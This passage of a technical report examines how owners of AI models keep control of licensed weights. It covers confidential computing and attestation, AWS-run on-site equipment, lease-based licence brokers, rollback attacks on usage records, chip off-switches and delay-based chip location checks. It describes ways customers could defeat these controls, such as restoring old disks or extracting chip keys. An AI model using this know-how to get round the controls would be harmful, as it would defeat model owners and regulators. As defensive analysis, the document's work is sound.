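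AWS installs the chips, networks and storage, and estimates that the system will be working three to six months after it receives a finished data centre. Only AWS staff may operate the equipment. Customers reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, the same interface they would use in the ordinary cloud, so a bank's programmers can send prompts and receive answers but do not administer the machines.

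Under NVIDIA's architecture, the bank would hold the encrypted files, control the host and start the virtual machines itself. In the AWS arrangement, AWS does those jobs, and Anthropic already trusts it. AWS manages the software and the capacity, so it can know how many copies are running. The bank could try to break into the equipment, but it has no administrator's account to misuse.

AWS also limits its own staff's access to its servers through a system called Nitro, now in its seventh version. AWS says its staff have no way to log in to the hosts or read the virtual machines' memory, and Amazon says the new version extends this protection to Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium chips. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. These claims about Nitro's protections are hard for outsiders to check. Pattern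 Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review of Nitro by the security firm NCC Group, but it predates the seventh version.

Amazon says AWS meets the security requirements that Anthropic set. The equipment stays connected to an AWS region, one of the company's ordinary cloud locations. Business Quarter describes the connection as a management link, with prompts and answers staying on site unless the customer chooses to use outside services. Anthropic's diagram, as described in HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), shows automated safety checks running on site too and software updates arriving through the region. An owner that hands over encrypted weights would have to build those checks into the image and persuade each customer to install the updates.

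The arrangement complicates the registry entry because the bank houses the machines but AWS runs them. Several organisations may also share one site if they form what AWS calls a trusted community, such as the agencies of one government. The entry would have to name AWS as the operator and list the users separately. Otherwise, an inspector following up a complaint about one agency could visit the wrong one.

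The customer also depends heavily on AWS and can't run the system without it. The customer can restrict access to its data and keep some of its encryption keys outside AWS, and AWS will discuss requirements such as security clearances for local staff. However, the system is designed to have an outside connection, so a defence ministry that allows none would probably still want encrypted weights on its own machines.

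### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode slows a model down because the processor and GPU have to encrypt the instructions and data that pass between them. NVIDIA reports a loss of between 1% and 7.5% of output, which its own engineers measured on an HGX B300 system with Intel processors, running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. They tested the system with confidential mode on and off, at loads of 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

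| Length of prompt and answer, in tokens | Smallest loss of output | Largest loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0%, with 4 requests | 7.5%, with 128 requests |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0%, with 32 requests | 3.6%, with 256 requests |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations it tested reached that figure, and the average loss was 3.9%. On the bank's 32 chips, that would be slightly more than one chip's worth of work. The loss was smaller for longer prompts, which fits NVIDIA's explanation that encryption adds overhead each time the processor sends work to the GPU, which matters less for larger pieces of work.

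The test used inference software with recent fixes for confidential mode, so an operator with older software might see a larger loss. The results come from a system of up to eight GPUs, so they provide little evidence about a model spread over two servers. But if the real figure is close to this, few owners or customers will reject the protection because of speed. The engineering work and the dependence on suppliers are likely to be bigger drawbacks for them.

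### Trusting the chip makers

Every check in the procedure depends on a signature that the verifier accepts because a manufacturer vouches for it. NVIDIA puts the signing key into the GPU, and it can also run the service that checks the GPU's signature and compares the evidence with a list of known good values. Intel or AMD plays a similar role for the processor. A manufacturer could certify a fake chip by mistake, because of an intruder or under a government's orders, and the model owner would have no independent way of finding out.

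Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks like this, which come with the components, from mistakes a company makes when putting them together. The component risks include flaws in the chip's isolation, weaknesses in the encryption and tampering with the hardware before it reaches the data centre. They recommend following security disclosures and patching quickly. For the highest security level, they repeat RAND's advice that owners employ a team to hunt for unknown flaws in the components.

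NVIDIA's threat model sets out its own exclusions quite plainly. The design is meant to stop people with privileged access to the host, storage or network from reading the weights. It does not cover:

- a malicious image from the model's owner
- a security hole in the inference software
- an application that records customers' data
- a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key service
- *side channels*, which are clues such as timing that leak from a running chip
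- physical attack on the machine

The operator can also switch the machine off or cut its network connection. That would disrupt service for the bank's customers, but it wouldn't expose the weights.

The architecture has a version for Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* covers it in one short paragraph, which mentions limits on the choice of runtime software and server configuration and refers readers to a separate document. A customer that already runs everything on Kubernetes should read that document before signing a licence that depends on the design.

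### When the suspect houses the machine

Researchers have published physical attacks that undermined attestation on some confidential computing chips. NVIDIA says its design isn't meant to protect against physical attacks. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE refers to the published research and does not claim to have solved the problem. The article also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

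That position is reasonable for the original use of confidential computing. A hospital that puts patient records in a large cloud worries about hackers and curious administrators. It has little reason to fear that the cloud company will take apart its own servers to read the records, and the company has strong reasons not to. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make such an attack not worth the trouble.

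An attack is a greater risk with a licensed model, because the weights are very valuable and the customer who might want to copy them has the machine in its own building, with as much time and privacy as it likes. The customer needs to defeat the protections only once, on one machine, because every instance holds the same weights. If it succeeds, the broker receives acceptable evidence, releases the key and logs an ordinary start. Withdrawing the machine's approval afterwards would stop later releases of the key but would not recover the copied weights.

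The value of attestation depends on whom the owner distrusts. It gives strong protection against an outside thief, a careless employee or an administrator tempted to copy a file. It also works fairly well against a bank that would run a third instance but wouldn't attack its own hardware. The owner can't rely on attestation alone against a customer willing to attack the hardware, especially one backed by a government's laboratories. For this reason, RAND asks for protected environments with defences against physical attack at its top two security levels.

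The remaining precautions mostly concern people and buildings. An owner can refuse to license its strongest models to customers it doesn't fully trust, require seals and inspections, or have a company such as AWS run the equipment. AWS's arrangement still leaves the machines in the customer's data centre, but a customer who wanted to tamper with them would have to do so while AWS manages them remotely and may send staff to repair them. If a model's theft would be a matter of national security, the owner may reasonably decide to keep the weights in its own cloud and sell only the model's answers.

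## Limiting the number of running copies and withdrawing permission

Attestation alone does not cap the number of copies, and NVIDIA's list of required capabilities for key release doesn't include a cap. To limit the Frankfurt bank to two instances, the model's owner has to count the copies it has allowed and lower the count when one stops. The owner also needs a way to withdraw permission from a machine that already has the key.

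### Licence servers

Software companies faced both problems with ordinary programs decades ago. A *node-locked* licence works on one particular computer, and the program checks the computer's identifier against the one in the licence file. A *floating* licence works on any computer in a network, but only on a fixed number at once. The program checks out a licence from a *licence server* when it starts and returns it when it closes. If every licence is out, the next user has to wait.

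FLEXlm was an early licence manager. The manual IBM distributes for it calls it the most popular in the industry and credits floating licences for its reputation. Revenera sells its successor, FlexNet, which can also mix the two kinds of licence or lock a licence to a computer's security chip. NVIDIA runs a similar system for software that lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Customers can use a licence server on NVIDIA's portal or install one on their premises.

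The count goes wrong most often when a machine disappears without returning its licence. If somebody forcibly switches off a virtual machine, NVIDIA's server keeps its licence checked out for seven days. A test laboratory that creates and destroys machines all day can therefore run out of licences while hardly using any. NVIDIA advises shortening the borrowing period. Revenera's support note *additional license consumed on client reconnection post heartbeat interval* describes a related error, in which the server counts a program again when it reconnects after a network break. The extra licence can stay checked out forever.

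These are nuisances for honest customers. Dishonest customers can often alter an ordinary program to skip the licence check. That is much harder with encrypted weights, because the model can't run without the key and the check sits inside the trusted execution environment.

### A broker that keeps count

A key broker can apply the floating licence to model weights by keeping a table of every copy it has approved, the chips each copy runs on and when its lease ends. When the bank starts a copy, the broker checks the machine's evidence and then counts the unexpired leases for the model and its derived files. It adds a row and releases the key only if there are fewer than two.

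Each key must also work for only one launch, as under the Weight Custody Manifest. Otherwise the bank could save the broker's reply and use it to start another copy.

*Cloning* means running several identical protected programs where the owner expects one. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a defence for small connected devices, in which the software that manages the protected programs counts how many with the same identity are active and rejects new ones at a set limit. That count covers a single device, whereas a broker has to count copies and enforce the limit across all the bank's servers.

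When a lease runs out, the software in the protected environment has to stop answering and erase both the key and the decrypted weights, so the total falls again. The number of running copies can't exceed the number of unexpired leases, as long as the approved software obeys the lease and never passes the key on. The owner must also keep a single table, because if it sets up a backup broker in another city and the two don't share records, the bank could get two copies from each.

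A lease's expiry depends on a clock, which the operator usually controls. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* describes virtual machines that appear unlicensed because their clocks have drifted from the server's. A bank that could set its clock back could extend its lease indefinitely. The protected software therefore needs a time signed by the broker at each renewal and a counter inside the processor to measure the time between renewals.

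When a copy crashes, the owner must decide whether to approve a replacement before the old lease expires. Suppose the bank reports that one of its two copies has crashed, with 20 hours left on the lease. The owner can't tell remotely whether the machine has crashed or is still running but disconnected from the network. If the owner approves the replacement immediately, the bank might run three copies for 20 hours. If the owner waits, an honest bank loses half its capacity for that time. A planned shutdown is easier to handle because the protected software can erase the key and send a signed confirmation. For crashes, the simplest remedy is to include a spare copy in the contract and count it toward the limit.

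### The restored-backup problem

Some sites can't contact the owner's broker, so the usage record has to stay on the site. Encryption keeps the bank from reading the record, and a signature exposes any change to it, but neither shows whether the record is the latest one. Suppose an offline machine has permission to run a model for 1,000 hours. The bank could copy the disk on the first day, use up the hours, and then restore the old copy. The restored record would be correctly signed and show 1,000 hours remaining.

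*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) called this a *rollback attack*. The slides for *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) give a financial example. An account holds 300, and its owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another. The owner then restarts the protected program from the record saved before the payments, which resets the balance to 300, and can send another 100 to a third person. Running two copies of the program has a similar effect, because an attacker can send the payments to one copy and read the balance from the other.

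The confidential virtual machines that protect model weights don't prevent disk rollback. *Rollbaccine* (2025) notes that developers move ordinary applications into them believing that the hardware guarantees data integrity, although whoever controls the disk can still return it to an earlier state.

The obvious defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. Each time the program saves its record, it raises the counter and stores the new value in the record. If the counter reads 58 after a restart but the record contains 57, the record is old and the program stops.

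Parno and colleagues explain how a crash can break this scheme. If the power goes out after the counter reaches 58 but before the program has saved record 58, only record 57 exists, and the program will always reject it. A bank that had paid for a year could lose its licence in a power cut. They solved this by keeping a short summary of all past requests in the protected memory and letting the program repeat its last request after a crash. The program must give the same output for the same input, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a request, and any different input fails the check against the summary.

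The main difficulty was the hardware. The *Trusted Platform Module*, a security chip found in many computers, was required to support only one counter increase every five seconds. Its small protected memory would survive about 100,000 writes, or less than 28 hours at one write per second. An optimised version of Memoir wrote to that memory only twice per start, extending its estimated life to 136 years, but the computer then needed a backup power supply.

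Matetic and colleagues found similar limits in the counters of Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of protected environment. Each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after 1.05 million writes. Neither limit matters much for a licence, since a program that recorded its use once an hour would take more than 11 years to make 100,000 writes. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the computer also deleted the counters, which is more serious for licensing. Licensing software therefore has to treat a missing counter as a violation, because treating it as a new installation would give the bank a fresh allowance.

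### Keeping the counter on several machines

ROTE has a group of machines store one another's counters instead of relying on one machine's memory. When a program updates its record, it sends the new counter value to the group. After a restart, it accepts the record only if the counter value in it matches the one the group holds.

The group has *n = f + 2u + 1* machines, where *f* is the number an attacker may have compromised and *u* is the number that may be unreachable. An update needs confirmation from *f + u + 1* of them. Any two sets of that size share at least *f + 1* machines, so the next check will include at least one honest machine that saw the latest update. With one compromised and one unreachable machine, the group needs four members and three confirmations. In tests on a local network, this added only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update.

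According to the abstract by Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the scheme only by returning every participating machine to its initial state. This protects a company well against hackers, but it protects a model owner poorly if the bank houses all four machines, because the bank can reset the whole group over a weekend. At least one machine that the scheme needs in order to run must be outside the customer's control, and a site that can reach such a machine could use the owner's broker instead.

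Later systems made replication easier to use. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) provides it for confidential cloud services, but developers have to change their applications to indicate when data needs replicating. *Rollbaccine* intercepts disk writes and replicates them automatically, so existing software can run unchanged. Neither system provides an outside witness for an isolated site.

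### How long copies run after renewal stops

An owner that wants to shut down copies could send a stop command, but an unwilling operator could block it. A lease avoids this problem because copies stop running unless the owner renews the lease. However, each copy can keep running until its lease expires.

Suppose 40 copies hold 24-hour leases that started at times spread evenly over the day, and each copy renews just as its lease expires. When the owner stops renewing the leases, one copy may have a few minutes left and another almost 24 hours. The average time left is 12 hours, so the copies run for about 480 more copy-hours in total. With start times spread this way, *N* copies with leases of *L* hours run for up to *L* more hours and about *N × L/2* copy-hours in total. If each copy wrote 256 answers at once, each at 20 tokens per second, 480 copy-hours would produce about 8.8 billion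 tokens.

If all 40 copies started together, for example after maintenance, the total could be anywhere from zero to 960 copy-hours, depending on when the owner acted.

A sensible operator would renew early, since a brief network fault at the last moment would stop the model. If each copy renews halfway through its lease, it has between 12 and 24 hours left while the network works. This raises the average time left to 18 hours and the total to 720 copy-hours, but lets the copies keep running through any network failure shorter than 12 hours.

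| Lease for 40 copies | Copy-hours after cut-off, renewing at expiry | Copy-hours after cut-off, renewing halfway | Failure that every copy survives, renewing halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 480 | 720 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 3,360 | 5,040 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 14,400 | 21,600 | 15 days |

If the owner's broker fails for more than half an hour, copies on one-hour leases begin to stop at every customer at once, including hospitals and banks that have done nothing wrong. A 30-day lease is short enough for dealing with an unpaid bill, but too long for a model that a regulator might need to stop because people were using it to attack computer systems. For such a model, the owner could reasonably require one-day leases and pay to run several brokers that share one table.

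Shorter leases also free the slots held by crashed copies sooner. At a site limited to two copies, a crash under a 30-day lease could leave the bank with one working copy for weeks unless the owner intervened.

### Connected and disconnected sites

A site with a permanent connection can use short leases, and the customer can't reset the owner's table by restoring a backup because the table is on the owner's machines. A defence ministry or a ship at sea may not have a permanent connection, but software companies already sell to such customers. For example, NVIDIA lets a computer on an isolated network use a node-locked licence from a local file. A customer can also run its own licence server from a downloaded file, which is valid for three years in NVIDIA's current system.

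Three years is a very long lease for a powerful model. If 40 copies had three-year licence files with evenly staggered start dates, they would run for a total of about 525,600 copy-hours after the owner stopped issuing new licences, more than a thousand times the total for one-day leases. The owner could sue or send inspectors in the meantime, but it would have no technical way to stop the copies.

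People can carry renewals to a site without a network. The protected software displays a nonce, a member of staff takes it to a connected computer, and the owner signs a renewal that contains it. The software must keep the nonce only in protected memory and create a new one whenever the machine starts. Otherwise, the licensee could restore an old disk and reuse the old renewal. Every power cut therefore requires another trip to fetch a renewal, which may be acceptable for an embassy but would be intolerable for a warship.

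| Connection | Where the count is | How withdrawal works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The owner's broker | Leases expire within hours or days | A fault at the broker or in the network stops service |
| Occasional, or by courier | The owner's records, updated at each exchange | Leases expire within weeks | The owner sees nothing between exchanges |
| None | A tamper-resistant device at the site | The licence runs out, perhaps after years | The customer has all that time to attack or reset the device |

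For a completely isolated site, the best available arrangement is probably a device with its own counter that only the owner can configure, along with seals and visits. *CRISP* (2024) uses a replay-protected area found on common flash storage chips as its counter, because it lasts longer and responds faster than other off-the-shelf options. A counter like this stops an ordinary administrator who restores a backup, but not a laboratory that can open the device, and the owner might not learn of such an attack until its next visit.

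### Licences for the chip

A lease on the model depends on the model's own software. Several researchers have proposed putting the limit in the AI chip instead, so that it applies to whatever the chip runs. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it has an unused permission from a regulator. The permission is a small file, so it can reach a chip with no network connection.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that existing chips might receive as a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use in about a week.

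When the chip starts, it searches its permanent memory for a licence that names it, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any it has used. If it finds none, it does no computing. Otherwise it records the serial number, adds the licence's cycles to an allowance and subtracts cycles as it computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and searches for another licence. Any remaining allowance is lost when the owner switches the chip off.

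The restored-backup problem also arises here, because a chip owner who can rewrite the record of used serial numbers can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording each licence in *eFuses*, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so the regulator could not cut a chip off much faster than that. A chip without secure memory could instead create a random request each time it starts and have the regulator sign it.

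Chip owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

RAND examined offline licensing in its 2024 study of hardware-enabled governance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance, so a smuggler with 10,000 such chips would have the computing power of about 100 licensed ones. RAND also considered a *Fixed Set*, in which chips could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of others. This would limit the size of a model a group could run quickly, but a large enough group could still hold several copies of a small model.

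Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access might defeat the firmware version by attacking a single point on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes thousands of separate *security blocks* spread across the chip. Each would control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop it unless there was a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

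The allowance in every block starts at zero when the chip powers on, and each licence is issued for a fresh random number from that block, so there is no saved allowance to restore. The aim is to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a secret project with a billion dollars, so unlocking a few chips with great effort would not count as failure. It might count as failure for a model owner, since one unlocked group of 16 chips could run a large stolen model.

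A chip licence also doesn't restrict what the chip runs. The bank's 32 licensed chips could run the two permitted copies, two copies of a stolen model or a dozen compressed ones. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular weights, so that the chip would perform some of the broker's functions.

### What exists in 2026

Companies already sell products that lose functions without a licence. According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, an unlicensed virtual GPU gradually slows until it is limited to 3 frames per second, and it loses CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on graphics chips. Ansari notes that RAND compared offline licensing to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for payment. The companies selling these products assume that customers would rather pay than attack the hardware.

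The parts of a broker that counts running copies of a model also exist, since licence servers, attestation and expiring credentials are established technology. The Weight Custody Manifest, though, came out only as a developer preview.

Off-switches in AI chips are much further away. Ansari rates them as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American policy research centre CNAS, estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to build secure enough hardware. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) reported that enforcement mechanisms in chips were still mostly policy proposals.

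Engineering is only one obstacle. Chip makers would have to build the mechanism, and customers have little reason to ask for it. US lawmakers have focused on where chips are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported in April that the Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of chips to foreign adversaries, was still moving through Congress. Even if a chip maker started now, most chips in use would lack the mechanism for years. Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware would take four years to become widespread enough.

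### Objections to a remote off-switch

Security engineers worry that an off-switch gives attackers a new target. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips to protect against theft. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case copies of the key are destroyed.

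Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes service less reliable. If any two of three parties can sign, a thief needs two keys, and a chip owner loses service only when two parties can't or won't sign. If all three have to sign, a thief needs three keys, but one party can stop every chip by refusing. A government would probably prefer to require all three signatures for issuing licences until it depended on the chips itself.

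CNAS rejects the comparison with a *back door*, a hidden way into a device. It argues that a chip can check a licence without monitoring what the user does, much as paid software checks a product key. This argument addresses concerns about spying reasonably well. It is weaker on concerns about losing service, because an attacker who blocks the supply of licences can stop a data centre's chips without getting inside them.

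Petrie would make licences last several days, to allow time to restore a connection or deliver new licences by satellite link or on a storage device. He accepts that faults in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work, but argues that chip designers already manage the same risk with other components. The *Dynamically Throttle* paper objects to complete shutdown because not every threat requires it and because stopping a whole chip interrupts everyone else who shares it. It favours chips that run at full speed until there is a reason to slow particular work.

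The concern about dependence on a foreign government is harder to answer. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that letting American authorities track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares this concern with European fears about the F-35 fighter jet, whose operators rely on American maintenance, software updates and data that Washington could withhold, even though the aircraft has no secret off-switch. He expects a real switch in AI chips to strengthen Europe's wish to make its own chips.

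One proposed remedy is to require several governments to agree. Ansari reports that researchers have suggested this but have not worked out the arrangements in detail, and rates cryptographic approval by several parties as speculative. Supporters also point out that the alternative may be no chips at all. CNAS and Petrie suggest that the US could allow sales it would otherwise forbid if the chips had licences it could stop renewing. A country with no other way to buy the chips might accept those terms, though it would still have a reason to look for another supplier.

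A lease on a model creates the same dependence on a smaller scale. If Washington ordered an American owner to stop renewing leases, as it ordered Anthropic to stop exporting two models in June 2026, a German bank with one-day leases would lose its copies within a day. Even if the contract promised 90 days' notice, the owner would have to obey the order. A 90-day lease would protect the bank better, because nobody can revoke a lease already stored on the bank's machines. But nobody could revoke it from a customer who was misusing the model, either, so an owner should be slow to offer long leases on its most dangerous models, even to customers with a good reason to want them.

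## Checking where the machines are

A machine can renew its lease from anywhere with a network connection, so somebody has to check its location separately. If the Frankfurt bank shipped its 32 chips abroad, attestation would still identify them and the key broker would still renew their leases, even though the registry lists them at a building in Frankfurt.

Most work on checking a machine's location remotely comes from export control, because of chip smuggling. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December 2026, after 11 hours of questions in Congress, he admitted that some had ended up in China. Nobody knows how many, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range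 from tens of thousands to a million.

The simplest ways to locate a chip are easy to fool. An operator can change a machine's apparent internet address by routing its traffic through a rented server in another country. GPS signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls, and people can fake them, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading proposal instead measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

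### Turning a delay into a distance

A *landmark server*, a trusted machine at a known location, sends the chip a nonce, the single-use random number also used in attestation. The chip signs the nonce with the private key its manufacturer put inside it and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature and records the time between sending the nonce and receiving the reply.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the chip is *d* kilometres away, the signal has to cover at least 2*d* kilometres, there and back. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds it can cover at most 200*t*. So 2*d* ≤ 200*t*, which gives

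*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose an export licence requires some chips to stay in Malaysia. A server in Kuala Lumpur sends a request to one of them and receives a signed reply 8 milliseconds later, so the chip is within 800 km of the server. Beijing is about 4,350 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 43 milliseconds. Even Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, which is too far for an 8-millisecond reply.

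The same reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 800 km circle also takes in Singapore, southern Thailand and much of Sumatra. A faster reply would shrink the circle, but not enough to distinguish a data centre on the coast of the Malaysian state of Johor from one across the strait in Singapore. The strait is about a kilometre wide, and one kilometre changes the round trip by a hundredth of a millisecond, which is less than the ordinary variation in the network. The method is therefore bad at showing which side of a nearby border a chip is on, though it is good at showing that the chip is a long way from China.

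A reply to a server in Frankfurt within 0.8 milliseconds would put the bank's chips within 80 km of it, well inside Germany. But the licence specifies a building, and even a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would only place the chips within 10 km, an area that covers much of the city.

The real bound is looser for two reasons. The server can't separate travel time from the time the chip spends signing, so every millisecond of signing adds 100 km. An operator could also cheat by using microwave links, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 8-millisecond reply would place the chip within 1,200 km, which still excludes Hainan.

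### Why only a quick reply counts

The chip cannot sign the nonce before receiving it, and no other machine can produce its signature. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to answer for a chip in Shanghai, but the computer would have to forward the nonce to Shanghai and wait for the signature. Forwarding only adds time, so a quick reply proves that the chip's key is nearby.

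A slow reply might mean that the chip is far away, that the traffic took a detour, that a network was congested or that the chip was busy. A missing reply might mean that the chip is broken, switched off or behind a firewall. The check can therefore confirm a chip's claimed location but can't disprove it. Since these problems never make a reply faster, the server can send many nonces and keep the shortest time, and a single 8-millisecond reply is enough even if the rest are slow.

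A chip that is where its owner says it is can pass only if a landmark server is fairly close, because data travels over the internet much more slowly than the physical limit. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times the minimum for fibre. With a round-trip limit of 6 milliseconds, the server would have to be within 100 km of the chip. Transformer reports an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

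Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must lie inside every server's circle. If the chip that answered the Kuala Lumpur server in 8 milliseconds also answered one in Singapore in 3, it is within 300 km of Singapore, which rules out Thailand. Extra servers also protect the check if someone has hacked or secretly moved one of them. They can't settle the Johor question, because the edge of every circle is equally imprecise.

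A stolen key would defeat all of this. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur holding the key could then answer every nonce in time while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. (They call these quirks fingerprints, but they are unrelated to model fingerprints.)

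As with off-switches in chips, the weakness matters more to a model owner than to an export agency, because a customer would need only 16 keys to run one large model in the wrong country.

### From proposal to product

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the original proposal, Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024. The paper compares several methods and favours delay checks, which it considers feasible in software alone and fairly cheap. Researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 chips, using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks. Transformer notes that a real system might therefore not need many purpose-built landmarks. Its operators would then have to trust the cloud company about where the servers are.

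PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had written its own optional software to estimate a chip's country from its delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the estimate is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. That is usually accurate enough to identify a country, but rarely a building.

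The software became Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026. Nvidia presents it mainly as a maintenance tool. A small program on each server reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and streams them to a cloud service. The program can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia publishes its source code. It also collects signed evidence from each GPU, daily or on request, and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which checks that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

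Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when the company announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. These customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the 140,000 that CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, estimates were smuggled to China in 2024.

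Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or how auditors will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties either.

It is also unclear who sees the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. But Nvidia describes the program as sending its readings to a service that Nvidia manages. TechCrunch is right about smuggled stock in any case, because a smuggler won't install the program. The requirement is still useful indirectly, because if a neocloud bought 5,000 chips and can show BIS only 3,000, the agency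 knows where to send an inspector.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check on advanced chips. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, clearing it for a vote in the full House.

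The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual act that sets military policy. The Senate's version included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the version the House had passed lacked comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, accepted the bill for the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

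A chip maker might comply with the act without switching on any delay check. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and signals from the chips. An attestation here is a company's word, without the cryptographic evidence that remote attestation provides. A model owner therefore couldn't assume that the chips in a customer's building were able to prove where they are.

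Industry has disputed whether chip signals would work at all. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America reports that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia does require its foreign customers to run location software, however, which makes it hard for the company to argue that such software is impossible.

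### Disputes over tracking chips

A chip in a warehouse or in a data centre with no outside connection can't respond to a nonce. If the law treats a missing response as a violation, every dealer with spare stock is in violation, but if the law excuses it, a smuggler can claim that the chips are in storage. Supporters reply that the bill also allows periodic on-site audits, which cover offline machines. That works, but the cheaper remote check still fails in the cases where a dishonest owner would want it to.

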